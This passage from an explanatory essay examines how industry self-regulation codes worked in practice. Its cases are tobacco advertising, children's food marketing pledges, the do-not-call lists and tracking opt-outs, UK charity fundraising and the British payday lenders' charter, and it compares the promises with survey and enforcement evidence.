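Meyner didn't check who was watching either. The companies had promised not to advertise to people under 21, and he relied on their judgement about which programmes appealed to that age group. The fine wasn't much of a threat, because brands typically spent $1m to $10m a year on advertising and the maximum penalty was 1% to 10% of one brand's annual advertising budget.

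The code was much more useful to the companies in Congress. In June 1964 the FTC ordered health warnings on every packet and in every advert. Tobacco's supporters in Congress argued that the industry should have a chance to show what it could do voluntarily. The resulting 1965 law required only a mild caution on the side of the packet, and barred the FTC from requiring warnings in adverts until mid-1969. Pontius thinks the code obviously helped win this delay. The chairman of the FTC said the code had produced "no material improvements in cigarette advertising".

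The code then remained nominally in place for decades. Richards, Tye and Fischer concluded in 1996, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, that companies had regularly violated its main provisions in letter and in spirit. The industry had quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after setting it up and left it out of the 1990 revision, but kept citing the code as a reason not to regulate its marketing. This is an extreme case of the hollowing that Buchanan and Barnett found in the Canadian mining code.

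Internal company documents that came out later support the cynical reading. Pollay and Dewhirst, in *The dark side of marketing seemingly "Light" cigarettes*, found that manufacturers feared weaker cigarettes might wean smokers off the habit and marketed them in ways that made them seem safer. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter proposing a voluntary code there as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government". A letter about the Middle East doesn't prove what American executives were thinking in 1964, but Time had already called the American code a clear attempt to head off the FTC.

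A law finally took cigarette commercials off American television, and the cigarette companies helped bring it about. In 1967 the FCC began requiring stations that showed cigarette commercials to give free airtime to antismoking messages, and in 1968 cigarette sales per person started to fall. Early in 1969 the FCC threatened to ban the commercials entirely. That summer, according to Time's *Tobacco*, the chairman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that all the manufacturers would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970, and asked for protection from competition law.

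The offer made commercial sense. A company that stopped advertising on television by itself would lose customers to its rivals. If all nine stopped together, they would save a lot of money on commercials, and the stations would no longer have to broadcast the antismoking messages. Broadcasters, who earned about $225m a year from cigarette adverts, were furious. The NAB wanted to phase the adverts out over three years and opposed any exemption from competition law.

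Congress eventually banned the broadcast cigarette adverts itself. President Nixon signed the law on 1 April 1970. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, it took effect on 2 January 1971 so that stations could sell cigarette commercials during the New Year's Day football games.

Cigarette adverts disappeared from television and radio, but cigarette sales rose afterwards, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The ban may still have had an effect, because sales might have risen faster without it, and most of the antismoking messages disappeared at about the same time. The companies could also still advertise elsewhere. The chairman of American Brands had predicted that the "battleground" would probably move to other media. Congress expected some advertising to move, so it let the FTC step in early if the companies moved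 into print on a massive scale.

### Who decides what counts as a children's programme?

Food companies spend nearly $2bn a year marketing to American children, according to *Changing the Channels* (2019), a report by the consumer campaign group CSPI. In 2007 the Council of Better Business Bureaus, which also ran NAD at the time, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI). Members pledge that their "child-directed" advertising will feature only healthier products. By 2017 the initiative had 18 members, including many of the biggest food companies.

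The members seem to have done roughly what they promised. *FACTS 2017* (2017), an independent assessment by the University of Connecticut's Rudd Center, used market research data to test the pledges after ten years. It found that many members had cut their advertising to children, especially on children's television. But the total number of food, drink and restaurant adverts that children saw on television rose by 8% between 2007 and 2013 before it began to fall.

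Some of this is free riding. When a cereal maker gives up a slot during a cartoon, a non-member can buy it. The UConn Rudd Center found that children saw significantly more adverts from companies outside the scheme. An earlier evaluation, *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised*, found that non-members were responsible for over a quarter of food advertising to children. Sweet makers were a particular gap until 2016, when eight of them joined a similar scheme.

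The rest of the explanation is that the companies that signed the pledge also helped decide what its words meant. At first, each member of the CFBAI chose its own audience threshold for "child-directed" and its own nutritional standard for "healthier". The scheme has since adopted common standards, but a programme still counts as child-directed only if children make up a large enough share of its audience.

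British advertisers used to work to a similar threshold. Under the old British rule, as MFMac's *The UK's new junk food advertising ban* (2026) describes it, companies couldn't advertise food high in fat, sugar or salt in any medium where under-16s made up more than 25% of the audience. Here is how that works for two made-up programmes:

| Programme | Viewers | Viewers under 16 | Share under 16 | Can a company advertise crisps? |
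|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon cartoon | 400,000 | 300,000 | 75% | No |
| Saturday night talent show | 8 million | 1.2 million | 15% | Yes |

The talent show reaches four times as many children as the cartoon, but the code bans crisp advertising only during the cartoon, where children make up a larger share of the audience. A company could move its whole budget from the cartoon to the talent show, comply fully, and advertise to more children than before. A compliance audit would miss this because the auditor would check children's share of the audience, not their number.

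The word "healthier" gives companies similar leeway. A company whose best-selling children's cereal is 35% sugar could cut the sugar to 30%, set 30% as its limit, and advertise the cereal as a better choice. The cereal would be better than it was, but still nearly a third sugar. Members had promised to use licensed characters, such as cartoon heroes, only to promote their "better-for-you" products. The 2009 evaluation found that none of the foods they promoted this way was healthy enough for children to eat every day.

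In fairness to the companies, cutting sugar is worth doing, and children did eventually see fewer adverts, which the UConn Rudd Center counts as a positive development. It's hard to say how much the pledges contributed, because children were probably also spending more time online, where the centre was worried about new forms of social media marketing.

In 2020, according to The Grocer, the UK government proposed a law to replace its threshold. Parliament passed the Health and Care Act in 2022, and according to Pinsent Masons (2026), a law firm, the government moved the start date from January 2023 to October 2025 and then to 5 January 2026. Companies now can't advertise less healthy food on television between 5:30am and 9pm, or in paid online adverts at any time. These adverts therefore can't run during the talent show either, unless it starts after 9pm. The ASA, the self-regulator, applies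 the rules through the existing advertising codes, now with the backing of an act of Parliament.

The industry promised to follow the new rules from 1 October 2025, three months before it had to. Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising* (2026) notes that a House of Lords committee considered this promise unenforceable. The trade body for food manufacturers says its members kept it anyway. That's to their credit, but the promise was easy to keep, because they had been preparing for an October start and could gain at most three months of adverts by breaking it.

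The law also has a definition problem, because it only covers adverts in which people could identify a less healthy product. A burger chain can't show its burger at teatime, but it can show its logo and a happy family. The law doesn't cover billboards either, and campaigners quoted in the BMJ Group's *Junk food advertising ban "loopholes" need to be closed, campaigners say* think these gaps weaken it considerably. The government delayed the ban for the last time partly to clarify the exemption for brand adverts.

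Even the official forecast is modest. The health department expects the ban to prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity and remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, according to ADPH's *Ban on adverts for less healthy food and drinks comes into force* (2026). That is a little under 600 calories a year for each of the UK's roughly 12.5 million under-16s, or two to three chocolate bars. Some children will cut back much more, and they may be the ones who most need to.

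## Did direct marketers let people opt out when opting out cost them sales?

Food companies promised to advertise only healthier products to children, but they helped decide what counted as a children's programme. Direct marketers, who sell by contacting people individually by phone, post or email, promised to leave people alone if asked. That promise sounds harder to dodge, but the marketers also decided how people had to ask.

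### A list in Farmingdale, New York

In 1985 the Direct Marketing Association (DMA), the American trade association for direct marketers, started the Telephone Preference Service, a national list of people who didn't want sales calls. Joining was free. Riehl (2003), in *Telemarketing*, a briefing for Congress, says people could join by mailing their name, address and phone number to a PO box in Farmingdale, New York. The DMA updated the list four times a year, and a request took a few months to take effect.

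The Direct Marketing Association told the FTC in its *Telemarketing Review* (2000) that its roughly 5,000 members had to check the opt-out list before cold-calling anyone, as a condition of membership. Using the list was optional for other firms.

The DMA could discipline members that ignored the list, but it had no power over other companies. In spring 2002 it cited five telemarketing companies for breaching its ethical guidelines. A week later, according to the trade publication Chief Marketer, it used those cases in a filing opposing a government do-not-call list. Five is a small number for an industry whose calls Americans answered about 16 billion times a year, according to a study the industry submitted.

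By 2000 the list had just over 3 million names, which the DMA called strong evidence that people knew about it. By 2003, after 18 years, it had 4.5 million names and covered roughly 4% of the country's about 105 million households.

The list did help the people on it. When the FTC (2003) asked the public about telemarketing, people who had joined said they got fewer unwanted calls but still got some.

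### Why a small list suited the telemarketers

A do-not-call list can save telemarketers money, because the people who hate sales calls most are the least likely to buy anything. Suppose each call costs a firm $1 and each sale earns it $40 before the cost of calling. The firm has 1,000 numbers to call:

| Type of person | Number of people | Share who buy | Profit per call | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
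| Hates sales calls | 50 | 1 in 200 | −$0.80 | −$40 |
| Finds them mildly annoying | 450 | 1 in 25 | $0.60 | $270 |
| Doesn't mind them | 500 | 1 in 20 | $1 | $500 |

If the firm calls everybody, it makes $730. If joining the opt-out list means mailing a request and waiting a few months, perhaps only the 50 people who hate the calls will join, and the firm's profit rises to $770. If joining takes a minute, the mildly annoyed people join too, and the profit drops to $500. The firm therefore gains from honoring the list only when joining is inconvenient.

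The DMA may not have planned this. Mailing a form was normal in 1985, most phone books explained how to join, and the DMA ran the service at a loss. But it had little reason to make joining easier, and it asked the FTC not to do anything that would make the list more expensive to run.

People could also refuse calls one company at a time. Since the 1990s, federal rules had required each telemarketer to keep a list of people who had asked it not to call again. The DMA called this "the ultimate form of consumer choice", because people could pick which companies to refuse. It warned that an across-the-board list would take that choice away, although it had been running one itself for 15 years.

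The company-by-company system was also easy for companies to defeat. People told the FTC that they had to ask every new caller to stop, that companies ignored their requests, and that some telemarketers hung up when they asked. The person who took the request worked for the firm that would lose sales by granting it, much as payday lenders controlled borrowers' access to repayment plans.

### The government's list

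The FTC announced a national Do Not Call Registry in December 2002. It praised the DMA's service but criticized it because participation was voluntary and the DMA could punish only its own members.

The DMA had argued that its list covered 80% of the industry, while the government's would cover less than half of telemarketing calls. This was a reasonable point at the time, because the FTC had no authority over banks, airlines or phone companies. In June 2003 the FCC, which did, brought them under the same registry. Even if 80% of the industry checked the DMA's list, a list that covered 4% of households would have stopped only about 3% of calls.

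The DMA's economic case had similar problems. Its chief executive, Robert Wientzen, complained of "huge taxpayer expense", but the FTC planned to recover the cost through fees on telemarketers. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003) put that cost at $16m. The DMA also warned of harm to an industry with $661bn of annual sales and 6 million workers. By the DMA's own figures, about $388bn of those sales went to other businesses, which a list of household numbers would barely affect. Some firms predicted they would lay off up to half of their staff, but the FTC noted that they offered no analysis to support this.

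The free speech argument was better. In January 2003 the DMA sued, claiming that the registry violated the First Amendment and that the FTC had exceeded its powers, and other telemarketers brought a similar case in Colorado. A Colorado judge held that it was unconstitutional for the registry to stop companies from calling while exempting charities and political campaigns, and an Oklahoma judge held that the FTC lacked the authority to run the registry. The Colorado judge had a point, because a call from a charity can be as intrusive as a sales call.

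The appeal court rejected both rulings in February 2004, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeals Upholds Constitutionality of National Do Not Call Registry*. FTC chairman Timothy Muris welcomed the decision as recognising people's right to choose to be free of these calls (*Statement of FTC Chairman Timothy J. Muris*, 2004). Each household decided for itself whether to block the calls, so the government wasn't silencing telemarketers in general.

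People could join the government's registry online or with a free call from the phone they wanted to register. They registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days, according to Newswav's *Over 250 million spam numbers have been logged*. The DMA's list had taken 18 years to reach 4.5 million names. The comparison is a little unfair, because one household can register several numbers and the government's launch got far more publicity. But the registry had over 50 million numbers by the time enforcement began in October 2003, about 125 million by 2006, and 258.5 million in September 2025.

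A company that ignored the registry risked a fine of up to $11,000 for each violation, and the FTC could pursue it whether or not it belonged to a trade association. The FTC's *Additional Report to Congress* (2009) lists 61 cases since early 2004 and nearly $21m in civil penalties.

The best evidence that calls fell is a Harris Poll from October 2007. More than 90% of people who had registered said they got fewer unwanted calls, and 18% said they got none. These are recollections, not counts of calls, but a drop that nine in ten registrants noticed was probably large.

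The do-not-call registry may have led to more sales calls for people who stayed off it. Goh, Hui and Png (2015), in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, found that a 1% increase in the first wave of registrations was associated with a 3.1% increase in later ones. Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, suggests that the registry separated people who weren't interested in sales calls from those who might be, which would make the remaining numbers more valuable to call. The extra calls may then have given people who hadn't registered a reason to do so.

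The DMA closed its own list to new names on 1 November 2006. Goldberger wrote in *A Message from the Direct Marketing Association* that the list now duplicated the government's and was an unnecessary expense for members, who would stop checking it at the end of 2011. The DMA kept it open for residents of Maine, Pennsylvania and Wyoming because those states had made it their official registry by law.

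The law professor Eric Goldman offers possible reasons why the Telephone Preference Service failed, including low publicity, weak sanctions, an awkward sign-up process and a "fox-guarding-the-henhouse problem" (Goldman, in *DMA Quietly Kills Telephone Preference Service*). He says he doesn't know which mattered most. The speed of sign-ups for the federal do-not-call list in 2003 suggests that publicity and convenience mattered a lot, since millions of people wanted such a list but had not joined the existing one.

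### Callers who never check the list

A do-not-call list only restrains callers who check it, and fraudsters don't. From October 2026, telemarketers that do check must pay $85 per area code, or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

Fraudsters rely heavily on robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message. These calls are so cheap to make that it hardly matters if nearly everyone hangs up. A sales robocall is illegal without the recipient's written permission, even if their number is not on the registry. Americans received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026).

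The FTC received 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the year to September 2025, and *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (FTC, 2025) shows that about 61% of them concerned robocalls. Wientzen had complained in 2002 that the registry would punish reliable marketers for the sins of "fly-by-night scammers". He was partly right, because the registry restrained reliable marketers and did little about scammers. But people had also wanted the reliable marketers to stop calling.

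In the penalty formula, the chance of detection is close to zero for a caller who hides behind a fake number in another country, so a large fine makes little difference. The phone companies that carry the calls are easier to find, and the FTC has sued internet phone providers that helped illegal callers. Complaints in 2025 were about 48% below their 2021 level, although they had risen since 2024. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted in November 2026 to stop several Chinese telecoms firms from getting direct access to American phone numbers. These measures use phone companies as gatekeepers, as the ASA does with newspapers and social media platforms.

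### Opting out of tracking

Online advertisers repeated much of the telemarketers' experience. Adverts sell for more when the advertiser knows something about the viewer. Advertising networks learn about viewers partly through cookies, small files that websites store in a person's browser. A network can put an identifying number in a cookie and recognise that browser on thousands of other sites.

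In the late 1990s the FTC was considering asking Congress for a law on this tracking. Advertising networks responded by forming the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), which published a code in 2000 and offered people a way to opt out. The FTC commended the code but still recommended a law, which Congress did not pass. The campaign group World Privacy Forum reported in 2007 that the NAI's membership had fallen to two companies within a few years, before growing again. This looks like free riding once the threat of a law had gone.

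The NAI's opt-out was itself a cookie that marked a browser as belonging to someone who didn't want targeted adverts, so people had to opt out separately on every browser and device they used. Clearing their cookies also deleted the opt-out, and the people most worried about tracking were probably the most likely to clear them.

McDonald and Cranor (2010) showed people the NAI's explanation of its opt-out cookies in *Beliefs and Behaviors*, and only 11% understood it. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a wider coalition that included the DMA, then began to put a small triangular icon on targeted adverts, usually with the word "AdChoices", which people could click for information and an opt-out. Leon and colleagues tested the icon and its wording on about 1,500 people in *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Privacy Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012). Most of them thought that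 clicking would make more adverts pop up. More people thought "AdChoices" was a way to buy advertising space than realised it would let them opt out.

Companies could also comply with the NAI's code and keep tracking people who opted out, because it required members to stop targeting adverts at them but not to stop collecting data about them. Jonathan Mayer of Stanford University tested 64 NAI members for *Tracking the Trackers* (2011) and found that 33 of them left tracking cookies in place after he opted out. Most of these companies had not broken the code, though at least eight had promised in their own privacy policies to stop tracking.

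Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of the adverts shown in the United States went to people who had used the Digital Advertising Alliance's opt-out. Those adverts earned 52% less than similar adverts shown to other people.

Multiplying the two figures gives an industry cost of about 0.12% of revenue, or $1.20 in every $1,000. If half of the audience had opted out and prices had stayed the same, the cost would have been $260 in every $1,000. The industry's promise was affordable because hardly anyone opted out. A perfectly easy opt-out would surely have attracted more than 0.23%, though not everyone, because some people don't mind targeted adverts and a few prefer them.

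The obvious improvement was a single browser setting. Browser makers developed one called Do Not Track, which sent every site a user visited a request not to track them, and in February 2012 the DAA promised at a White House event to honour it. A few months later Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn the setting on by default. The DAA refused to honour a signal that users hadn't chosen. The objection was fair, but users hadn't chosen to be tracked either. The DAA left the talks on a common standard in September 2013, and most advertising companies ignored the signal.

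The law eventually required some companies to honor a browser signal. California's privacy act took effect in 2020, and its regulations require companies to treat a signal called Global Privacy Control as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2m to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. From January 2027 another Californian law will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal.

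Apple got faster results as the gatekeeper for iPhone apps. In April 2021 it began to require apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote most of the wording and made both answers equally easy to tap. Meta, which owns Facebook, expected the change to cost it about $10bn of revenue in 2022. Apple also sells adverts, so it had its own reasons to hinder Meta, but the episode shows that a lot of money depended on who designed the question.

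### Charities did it too

This can happen without a profit motive. British charities raise much of their money by writing to and phoning people who have given before, and until 2016 they regulated this themselves. Their professional body, the Institute of Fundraising, wrote the code. The Fundraising Standards Board (FRSB), which charities could choose to join, handled complaints from people who had already complained to the charity.

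Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for the Royal British Legion for most of her life, died by suicide in May 2015. Newspapers reported that charities had been overwhelming her with requests for money. Her family said the requests were intrusive but not to blame for her death.

The FRSB found that 99 charities had her details. About 70% of them had got those details from someone else, often another charity. The FRSB estimated that charities sent her 466 letters in 2014, up from 119 in 2000.

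That is about nine letters a week, but fewer than five a year from each charity, so each could reasonably have thought it was writing to her only occasionally. The donors' patience was a shared resource, like the lobsters at Port Lincoln, and every charity had an incentive to use it before the others did. A charity that wrote less often would have lost donations to the others, and she would have received almost as many letters. The code limited how each charity behaved, but nobody was responsible for the total number of letters a donor received.

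A government-commissioned review by Sir Stuart Etherington, the head of the main association for voluntary organisations, recommended replacing the FRSB. The Fundraising Regulator took over in July 2016, funded mostly by a levy on charities that spend £100,000 or more a year on fundraising. It isn't a state body, but Parliament had just given ministers reserve powers to impose regulation if it failed. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, used existing powers to fine the RSPCA £25,000 and the British Heart Foundation £18,000 in December 2016 over their use of donors' data, and fined 11 more charities the following April.

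Etherington had also proposed a Fundraising Preference Service that would let people stop requests from all charities at once. Charities objected that people would cut off causes they cared about when they only wanted fewer letters, which is probably true of some donors. The service that opened in July 2017 required people to name each charity they wanted to stop hearing from, so somebody in Cooke's position would have had to name 99.

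## Which promises did payday lenders keep, and which did they break?

Telemarketers and charities could make it awkward for people to say no. Payday lenders had more power over their customers, many of whom had already spent the money and couldn't repay it on time. In 2012 British payday lenders promised to treat their customers better. Within a year a government department and a charity had asked thousands of borrowers whether the lenders were doing so, so we can check this code one promise at a time.

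### How a payday loan makes money

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower usually repays in one payment on the next payday. *Payday Loans* (2013), a review by the Office of Fair Trading, which then licensed British lenders, puts the average loan in 2011–12 at about £270 for 30 days. Lenders charged about £25 per £100, so someone who borrowed £270 owed about £337.50 a month later.

A borrower who can't repay the £337.50 due may be able to roll the loan over by paying another fee to extend it. If the fee stays the same, the borrower pays £67.50 now and still owes £337.50 a month later, because none of the fee reduces the debt. After four rollovers and a final repayment, the borrower has paid £337.50 in charges on a £270 loan.

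Most lenders collected their money through a continuous payment authority, which lets a business take payments from a customer's bank card without asking each time. A lender could use it to collect on payday, before the borrower paid rent. These authorities don't have the common rules and guarantee that direct debits do. Some lenders took repeated part payments over days or weeks, and some borrowers didn't have enough left for basic needs.

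In figures the Office of Fair Trading collected from 190 lenders, borrowers rolled over or refinanced 28% of loans at least once, and those loans brought in almost half of the revenue. The 5% of loans that borrowers rolled over four or more times brought in 19%. On average, each of these loans therefore brought in about five and a half times as much as a loan that was never rolled over, which is close to the fivefold difference in the £270 example (five charges instead of one).

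Staff at two large high-street firms told inspectors that managers saw rollovers as key "profit drivers", and one firm instructed staff in its training manual to promote them. Another lender ran a loyalty scheme that offered discounts after 13 loans and counted rollovers towards the total. Inspectors also found a file in which staff debated whether to consider a customer who had rolled over a loan 36 times for a hardship plan.

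Most loans never came close to this point, and market research suggested that most customers were happy. But competition did little for borrowers who had trouble repaying. Borrowers chose lenders mainly for speed, so a lender that checked their finances carefully risked losing them to one that didn't. Once a borrower needed a rollover, their lender faced no competition.

Most of the Office of Fair Trading's inspections took place before the lenders' new code started, so we can't use them to find out who broke it, but we can use them to see how much money the lenders were promising to give up.

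### What the lenders promised

Citizens Advice Scotland traces the code to a campaign by debt charities. After the campaign, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS) met the four main payday lending trade associations, whose members made up about 90% of the market. The associations published a Good Practice Customer Charter in July 2012. It took effect on 26 November 2012, along with a longer addendum to their existing codes.

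Lenders promised to make the cost of a loan clear and to check that the borrower could afford it. They also promised not to press anyone to roll over a loan, and to repeat the affordability check before agreeing to a rollover. They would explain the continuous payment authority, including how to cancel it, and give three days' notice before using it. They would treat borrowers in difficulty sympathetically, tell them about free debt advice, and freeze interest and charges once they were paying under a reasonable plan, or after 60 days without payment at the latest.

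These promises are unusually specific. A chemical firm could satisfy Responsible Care by using less office paper, but a lender that promised to freeze interest can keep that promise only by freezing it.

Enforcement was much weaker than the promises. Each lender sent its trade association an annual statement of compliance and could expect periodic independent visits. The punishments were written warnings, recommendations about future conduct and, at worst, expulsion. An expelled lender could keep lending, because its licence came from the Office of Fair Trading. In the £270 example, a lender that refuses to freeze charges earns up to £67.50 a month from that customer, while a written warning costs it nothing.

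### What borrowers said

The charter committed the associations to a review in summer 2013. BIS ran two online surveys that July and August for *Making Consumer Credit Markets Fairer* (2013) and got usable answers from 4,008 customers and 44 lenders. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that advises people on debt and other problems, was already running its own survey of payday borrowers and collected about 600 responses in the same weeks.

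The table shows the share of customers who said their lender kept each promise. The last column shows the share of lenders whose own answers indicated that they kept it.

| Promise | Customers, BIS survey | Customers, Citizens Advice survey | Lenders' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total cost of the loan clear | 97% | 80% | not asked |
| Warn that the loan isn't for long-term borrowing | 88% | 44% | not asked |
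| Check the customer's finances before lending | 80% | 42% | 100% |
| Make the cost of a rollover clear | 78% | 39% | not asked |
| Give three days' notice of a card payment | 77% | 28% | 92% |
| Not press the customer to roll over | 76% | 30% | 60% |
| Explain how to complain | 75% | 24% | not asked |
| Explain how the continuous payment authority works | 68% | 15% | 81% |
| Explain the risks of a rollover | 55% | 20% | not asked |
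| Explain how to cancel the payment authority | 43% | 5% | not asked |
| Check the customer's finances before a rollover | 38% | 9% | 69% |
| Treat customers in difficulty sympathetically | 28% | 17% | 84% |
| Offer to freeze interest and charges | 19% | 15% | 97% |
| Mention free debt advice | 14% | 10% | 93% |

Lenders kept the promise at the top and broke the ones at the bottom, according to both groups of customers. BIS concluded that "self-regulation is not working effectively". Citizens Advice's *Payday loan cap needs to be coupled with more choice for consumers* is harsher, after a full year and 4,031 loans. The charity judged that lenders had kept one of the charter's 14 promises, to explain the loan and its cost, and broken 12. It couldn't tell whether they had kept the remaining one.

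### How far to trust the surveys

Neither survey used a random sample. BIS asked businesses and charities to publicise its questionnaire, and anyone who had taken out a payday loan could answer. Citizens Advice gathered responses online, on high streets and in its own bureaux, where people often go because they are already in debt.

Figures that lenders gave the Office of Fair Trading provide a rough check on the BIS and Citizens Advice surveys. Lenders reported that 28% of loans were rolled over and about a third were repaid late or never. In the BIS survey, 17% of customers had rolled over a loan and 11% had trouble repaying. In the Citizens Advice survey, 68% had rolled over and about three-quarters had trouble repaying. The comparison is inexact because the lenders' figures count loans instead of people and predate the charter. But the typical borrower was probably somewhere between the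 two samples, and closer to BIS's.

The two surveys differ widely on some promises and hardly at all on others. The gap is 46 percentage points on pressure to roll over but only four on freezing charges. This is probably because the questions about freezing charges, sympathy and debt advice only concern people who had trouble repaying. Both surveys covered the same sort of customer on these questions, and the answers were bad in both. People who roll over are a more mixed group. Some are a few days short of money and some have rolled over a dozen times, and Citizens Advice probably heard more from the second kind.

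Customers can also be wrong about what happened. A lender might check their finances with a credit reference agency without their noticing, so the figures for affordability checks may be too low. But some of the confusion suggests that lenders didn't explain repayment clearly. Only 28% of BIS's respondents said they repaid through a continuous payment authority. The department thought the true share was very unlikely to be that low, because at least one of the biggest lenders accepted no other method. In the Citizens Advice survey, 83% said the lender had made clear how they would repay, but the same proportion didn't know whether that meant a direct debit or a continuous payment authority.

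The lenders' answers are the least reliable column, since lenders had a strong incentive to describe themselves well. They could do so without lying. BIS asked whether lenders took steps such as freezing interest, and a lender that did this for one struggling customer in ten could truthfully say yes.

Lenders also reported some failures. Only 37% gave an answer that matched their promise to leave customers alone for 30 days while they tried to agree a repayment plan. Only 28% clearly had a policy or legal check to avoid aiming their marketing at financially vulnerable people.

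### Did compliance fall as the promises got more expensive?

Lenders seem to have kept the promises that cost them little and broken the ones that cost them more, though nobody measured what each promise cost, so the ranking involves some judgement. Telling a customer that a £270 loan will cost £67.50 loses the lender very little business, because people who need money tonight mostly aren't comparing prices. Freezing the charges loses the lender £67.50 a month. Customers reported being told the cost in 97% of cases and having charges frozen in 19%.

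Free debt advice seems to be an exception. Mentioning a charity takes one sentence, yet it has the worst score in the BIS survey. A debt adviser will tell the customer to stop rolling over the loan and ask for a repayment plan, and may do the negotiating. Explaining how to cancel a continuous payment authority is similar, because a customer who cancels it can pay the rent before repaying the lender. Both promises cost lenders little to carry out, but lenders lost money if customers acted on the information.

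Two pairs of rows in the table make a better test, because the promise stays the same while the money at stake changes. Lenders promised to explain the cost of both first loans and rollovers. The share of customers who got a clear explanation fell from 97% for first loans to 78% for rollovers in the BIS survey, and from 80% to 39% in the Citizens Advice survey. Lenders also promised to check affordability both times, but the share of customers who noticed a check fell from 80% to 38% in one survey and from 42% to 9% in the other.

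A check before the first loan protects the lender, who could lose the whole £270 if the customer disappears. A check before a rollover is much less attractive, because if the customer fails it, the lender has to give up a fee it could have collected that day.

The main rival explanation is the law. The Consumer Credit Act already required lenders to give cost information and assess creditworthiness before lending, and the Office of Fair Trading found that compliance was generally higher where the law set out a specific duty. So lenders may have done well on initial costs because the law required it, and badly on debt advice because only guidance and a charter did. I doubt the law fully explains the pattern, since 43 of the 50 lenders inspected weren't explaining everything the Act required. The surveys can't separate the effect of law from the effect of cost, because the cheapest promises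 to keep were also mostly the ones required by law.

Unhappiness might explain some of it too, since people in financial trouble are probably inclined to mark their lender down for everything. But whether the lender offered to freeze the interest is a matter of fact, unlike whether someone was sympathetic.

The three biggest lenders did better than the small ones on every promise in the table. For example, 71% of their customers got a clear explanation of the continuous payment authority, against 42% at smaller lenders. This fits the free riding example from the beginning, in which a firm with a larger share of the trade bears more of the legal risk it creates, but the big lenders may also just have had better websites. The gap was much smaller on the most expensive promises. For example, the big lenders offered to freeze charges for 20% of their struggling customers, and the small lenders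 for 14%.

In March 2013 the Office of Fair Trading told 50 payday lenders to fix their practices within 12 weeks or risk losing their licences, and for many of them that deadline had passed before the BIS survey began. But Parliament was already moving the regulation of lenders to a new body, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), with the transfer due in April 2014. Because a code can't delay a law that is coming anyway, a cheating lender's share of the added legal risk in the penalty formula falls to about zero. Each lender also had a year or so left to collect rollover fees under the old regime.

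### What changed when the rules became law

The FCA took over regulation on 1 April 2014 and limited how often lenders could roll over a loan or try to collect through a continuous payment authority. Lenders' practices improved slowly at first. Citizens Advice's *Payday lenders slow to improve practices* compares the first year of the charter with the first five months of the FCA's rules. The share of customers who reported a check before a rollover rose from 6% to 16%, and the share told about free debt advice rose from 9% to 19%. Offers to freeze charges rose only from 16% to 19%.

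Financial Reporter's *FCA investigation found "serious non-compliance" in all payday firms* covers the regulator's early review of a group of lenders under the new rules. The head of the lenders' trade body replied that the industry was "on a clear path of improvement" and that the worst lenders were leaving, and firms did leave the market.

Parliament had also told the FCA to cap the price of these loans, and the cap began on 2 January 2015. It has three parts:

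- Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day.
- Fees for defaulting can't exceed £15.
- The borrower can never pay more in interest and fees than the amount borrowed.

The daily limit barely reduced the cost of an average loan repaid on time. It allows lenders to charge £24 per £100 borrowed over 30 days, and the average had been about £25. It did restrain the most expensive lenders, some of whom had charged as much as £51.

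The other two parts limited charges on loans that weren't repaid on time. One lender had told the Office of Fair Trading that it added an average of £179 in fees in the 35 days after a missed repayment. It could now add at most £15, plus interest at no more than the original rate. Total charges on a £270 loan could not exceed £270, however long the debt lasted, so the customer who rolled over four times could no longer be charged £337.50. The cap made lending to people who couldn't repay much less profitable.

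FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) describes what happened to the market:

| | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1.7 million | 760,000 |
| Loans | 10.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Amount lent | £2.5bn | just over £1bn |

The cost of a typical loan fell from over £100 to about £60. Default rates in 2016 were around a third of those in 2014, according to the FCA. Research by the lenders' trade body and the consultancy Oxera found that late-payment and default charges used to bring in around half of lenders' revenue. Consultation responses citing that research put the later share at 20–25%.

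The cap isn't the only likely reason payday lending fell. The number of loans dropped by 54% between the first half of 2014 and the first half of 2015, but about two-thirds of that drop had happened by the second half of 2014, before the cap took effect. Lenders may have been preparing for the cap, but they were also cutting their marketing, facing new affordability rules and applying for authorisation from a stricter regulator. The FCA didn't try to separate these causes. It found that, with or without the cap, first-time borrowers were more likely to run into trouble on other debts within a few months than their credit history predicted.

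Many lenders left the market. The Office of Fair Trading knew of about 240 payday lenders in 2013. By spring 2018, around 90 firms were reporting new loans, according to the FCA's *Consumer credit — high-cost short-term credit lending data*, and two-thirds of those made fewer than 1,000 loans in the quarter.

Wonga, the best-known lender, collapsed in August 2018. The Conversation's *Wonga's collapse and what it means* blames the cap's effect on profits and a flood of compensation claims for loans made before the regulation. Money Age's *UK's largest payday lending firm QuickQuid closes* reported that QuickQuid, by then the largest lender left, later closed with thousands of claims outstanding. Both were among the three big lenders that had scored best on the charter. The compensation claims helped put companies out of business, whereas the charter's worst punishment was expulsion from a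 trade association.

### Did the borrowers go to loan sharks?

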